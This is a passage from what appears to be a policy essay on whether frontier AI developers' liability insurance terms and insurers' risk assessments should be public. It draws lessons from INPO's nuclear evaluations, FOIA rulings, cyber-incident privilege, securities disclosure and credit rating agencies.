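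A leak in 1993 provides a rough test of how much of what INPO learned reached the public. Critical Mass obtained confidential INPO evaluations and compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. By the group's count, the NRC had noted fewer than half the shortcomings that INPO found. INPO cited 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC addressed 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections covered matters beyond safety, so its list would naturally be longer. The Los Angeles Times could not confirm that the documents were genuine, but Kindley complained in the letter that someone had obtained INPO's reports "surreptitiously", which strongly suggests that they were.

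After the leak, INPO kept evaluating plants and working with the NRC. It even let the NRC paraphrase two of the leaked evaluations to answer senators' questions. Some older evaluations had also reached the public record, since a package of documents that the NRC (2020) posted online includes several from 1982 and 1983. Occasional publication clearly did not destroy the system, but employees may speak more freely when they expect a rare leak than when they know every report will be published. If INPO had shared its evaluations more widely in 1991 than in 1994, the leak may also have made it more cautious, although Kindley presented the restriction as standing policy.

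Aviation shows that people may report candidly even when the public can read what they wrote. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The system has received well over a million reports. The same method would be harder to use for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and a description of a model's behavior might be enough to identify its maker.

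### Changes in the law since 1992

The law has since moved further toward secrecy. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much individual stores took in from food stamps. It rejected the framework from the 1974 and 1992 rulings, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains. To withhold information, agencies no longer have to show that publishing it would cause competitive harm, according to London, Vulin and colleagues (2019). The Court left open whether the government must have promised to keep the information private. Several lower courts have since said no such promise is needed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

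The change makes an insurance mandate less likely to bring insurers' findings to the public. Under the 1992 ruling, the public could more easily obtain information that companies had to give the government than information they volunteered. A federal law that made developers file their insurers' reports would therefore have helped outsiders see them. Now an agency can often withhold such reports too, unless the law specifically requires publication. *More "Substantial Harm" Than Good* (Kirtley, Memmel and Anderson, 2020) criticizes the ruling that made this change and proposes rewriting the exemption.

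Journalists' one remaining argument is that releasing the record would do no foreseeable harm. Under a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to commercial information. But the court looked at harm to the company's commercial interests, which an agency could probably show for an embarrassing report on an AI model.

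The federal Act doesn't apply to the states, which regulate insurance and have their own public records laws. California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. A state office will instead publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027, so California officials, like the NRC's inspectors, will know more than they can tell the public.

### Lawyers and cyber investigations

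After a cyberattack, an insurer usually refers its customer to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators, partly to keep their reports under legal privilege. In the United States, a company can generally refuse to show an opponent its confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, or documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. The underlying facts are not protected, so a plaintiff can still ask an engineer under oath whether a server was missing an update, but a good investigator's report would save the plaintiff months of work.

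Courts do not always accept that these reports are privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million Americans. The bank had a contract with the investigators before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Lawyers concluded that a report becomes harder to protect as more people read it.

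In an earlier article based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how these lawyers keep findings out of the record. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and frequently refused to give insurers or regulators anything in writing about a breach. An insurer could therefore pay for an investigation and still not learn which safeguard had failed.

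Fear of lawsuits kept some cyber findings from being written at all, which is better evidence that candor depends on secrecy than anything the NRC put before the court in 1987. INPO's reports were written, and a few people could read them. An AI developer's lawyers would have the same reason to discourage a frank report after an accident. They would have less control over the logs of what a model did, because a company's ordinary records do not become privileged when it hires a lawyer.

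Lawmakers could limit how people use a report instead of limiting who can read it. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes, but federal law bars plaintiffs from using them as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would give developers less reason to keep findings out of writing, though plaintiffs could still use a published report to decide what to look for.

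### Prospectuses, leaks and surveys

Most of what outsiders know about frontier developers' insurance comes from sources created for other purposes. Securities law requires a company to describe its material risks, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, but generally doesn't require it to publish its liability limits, its premiums or insurers' refusals to cover it. Regulators could require companies to report refusals, but brokers would then probably ask insurers informally before applying. An underwriter could say no over the phone, and the company would have no refusal to report.

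Leaks can contain exact figures, but the person who leaks chooses which ones. A broker might want readers to know that cover is scarce, and a worried employee might pass on an alarming inspection report. People rarely leak that an insurer renewed a policy on the same terms. Companies tend to respond to leaks by showing documents to fewer people, and insurers could also put less in writing, as cyber lawyers do.

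Brokers regularly survey the insurance market and publish average price changes. This works for common kinds of insurance, but there are too few frontier developers for an average to keep their prices confidential. If a survey reported that five developers paid an average premium of 8 percent of the policy limit, a developer that paid 6 percent could work out that its rivals averaged 8.5 percent. Until the government withdrew it in 2023, American antitrust guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, generally treated such surveys as safe only if at least five companies took part and none supplied more than a quarter of the data. Developers with the worst terms would have the most reason not to take part, so the published average would probably be too low.

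### Publishing the terms of cover

Baker and Griffith want American securities regulators to make listed companies publish details of their directors' and officers' insurance, so that investors could use the price as a guide to how well a company is governed. Insurers have kept selling this cover in Canada despite such disclosure, so publication need not destroy the market. Critics worry that plaintiffs' lawyers would target companies with high coverage limits, but plaintiffs can already see the policies once a lawsuit is under way.

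If a developer's premium became public, the developer would have more reason to hide problems from its insurer. In the earlier example, hiding a bad test result saved a developer $80 million a year in premiums. If the higher premium also lowered the share price of a $1 trillion company by 1 percent, disclosing the result would cost its shareholders another $10 billion, 125 times as much. The threat of losing a $2 billion policy would do little to offset that incentive.

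Companies and insurers could also make the published price misleadingly low. A developer that would have paid $24 million for $300 million of cover could pay an $18 million premium and buy $6 million of safety advice from the insurer. It would then report a rate of 6 percent instead of 8. Regulators would therefore also have to require disclosure of side payments, refunds, exclusions and the retention.

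A policy's limit, retention and exclusions are safer to publish than its premium, because they reveal less about any single answer on the application. Outsiders could still learn from them, for example, that a developer's policy no longer covered damage by AI agents. A developer could try to avoid the embarrassment of such a disclosure by buying no policy, unless the law required one.

### Publishing insurers' assessments

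Weil goes further than Baker and Griffith by proposing that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He calls such disclosure duties standard practice, since insurers already file rates and policy forms with state regulators. But disclosing an opinion about how likely a named company is to cause a disaster would be new.

It would also be hard to prove an insurer's assessment false. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and one happens, the estimate may still have been reasonable. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem with opinions in share offerings, and ruled in 2015 that investors can sue if the company did not believe its opinion or misled them by leaving out facts. A court that applied this rule to an insurer would have to examine what the insurer knew about the developer's models. Under Weil's plan, regulators would not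 have to make that sort of technical judgment, but judges and juries might have to after a disaster.

Credit rating agencies have already shown how firms react to this kind of liability. In July 2010 Congress removed a protection against lawsuits over ratings that companies quoted in their prospectuses. The main agencies kept issuing ratings but refused to let companies quote them there. Securities rules required ratings in the prospectuses for many bonds backed by loans, so public sales of these bonds stalled until the Securities and Exchange Commission announced, within days, that it would not enforce the requirement.

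If insurers had to publish a risk assessment to sell a policy, they could still avoid publishing by not selling to frontier developers. Insurers that kept selling would be more likely to be sued for estimates that were too low than for ones that were too high, so they might overstate every developer's risk or publish a range too wide to be useful. They might also keep less detailed records, since a plaintiff could use an underwriter's private doubts to show that the insurer didn't believe its published estimate.

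Developers would tell insurers less if they expected the information to appear in a published assessment. They would have good reason to withhold some of it, because a description of weak defenses against model theft would help thieves. Lawmakers could require insurers to publish only an estimate and a short explanation, and to give the supporting evidence to a regulator in confidence. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to notice when the evidence did not support the estimate, so the regulator would need the technical staff that Weil hoped the government could do without.
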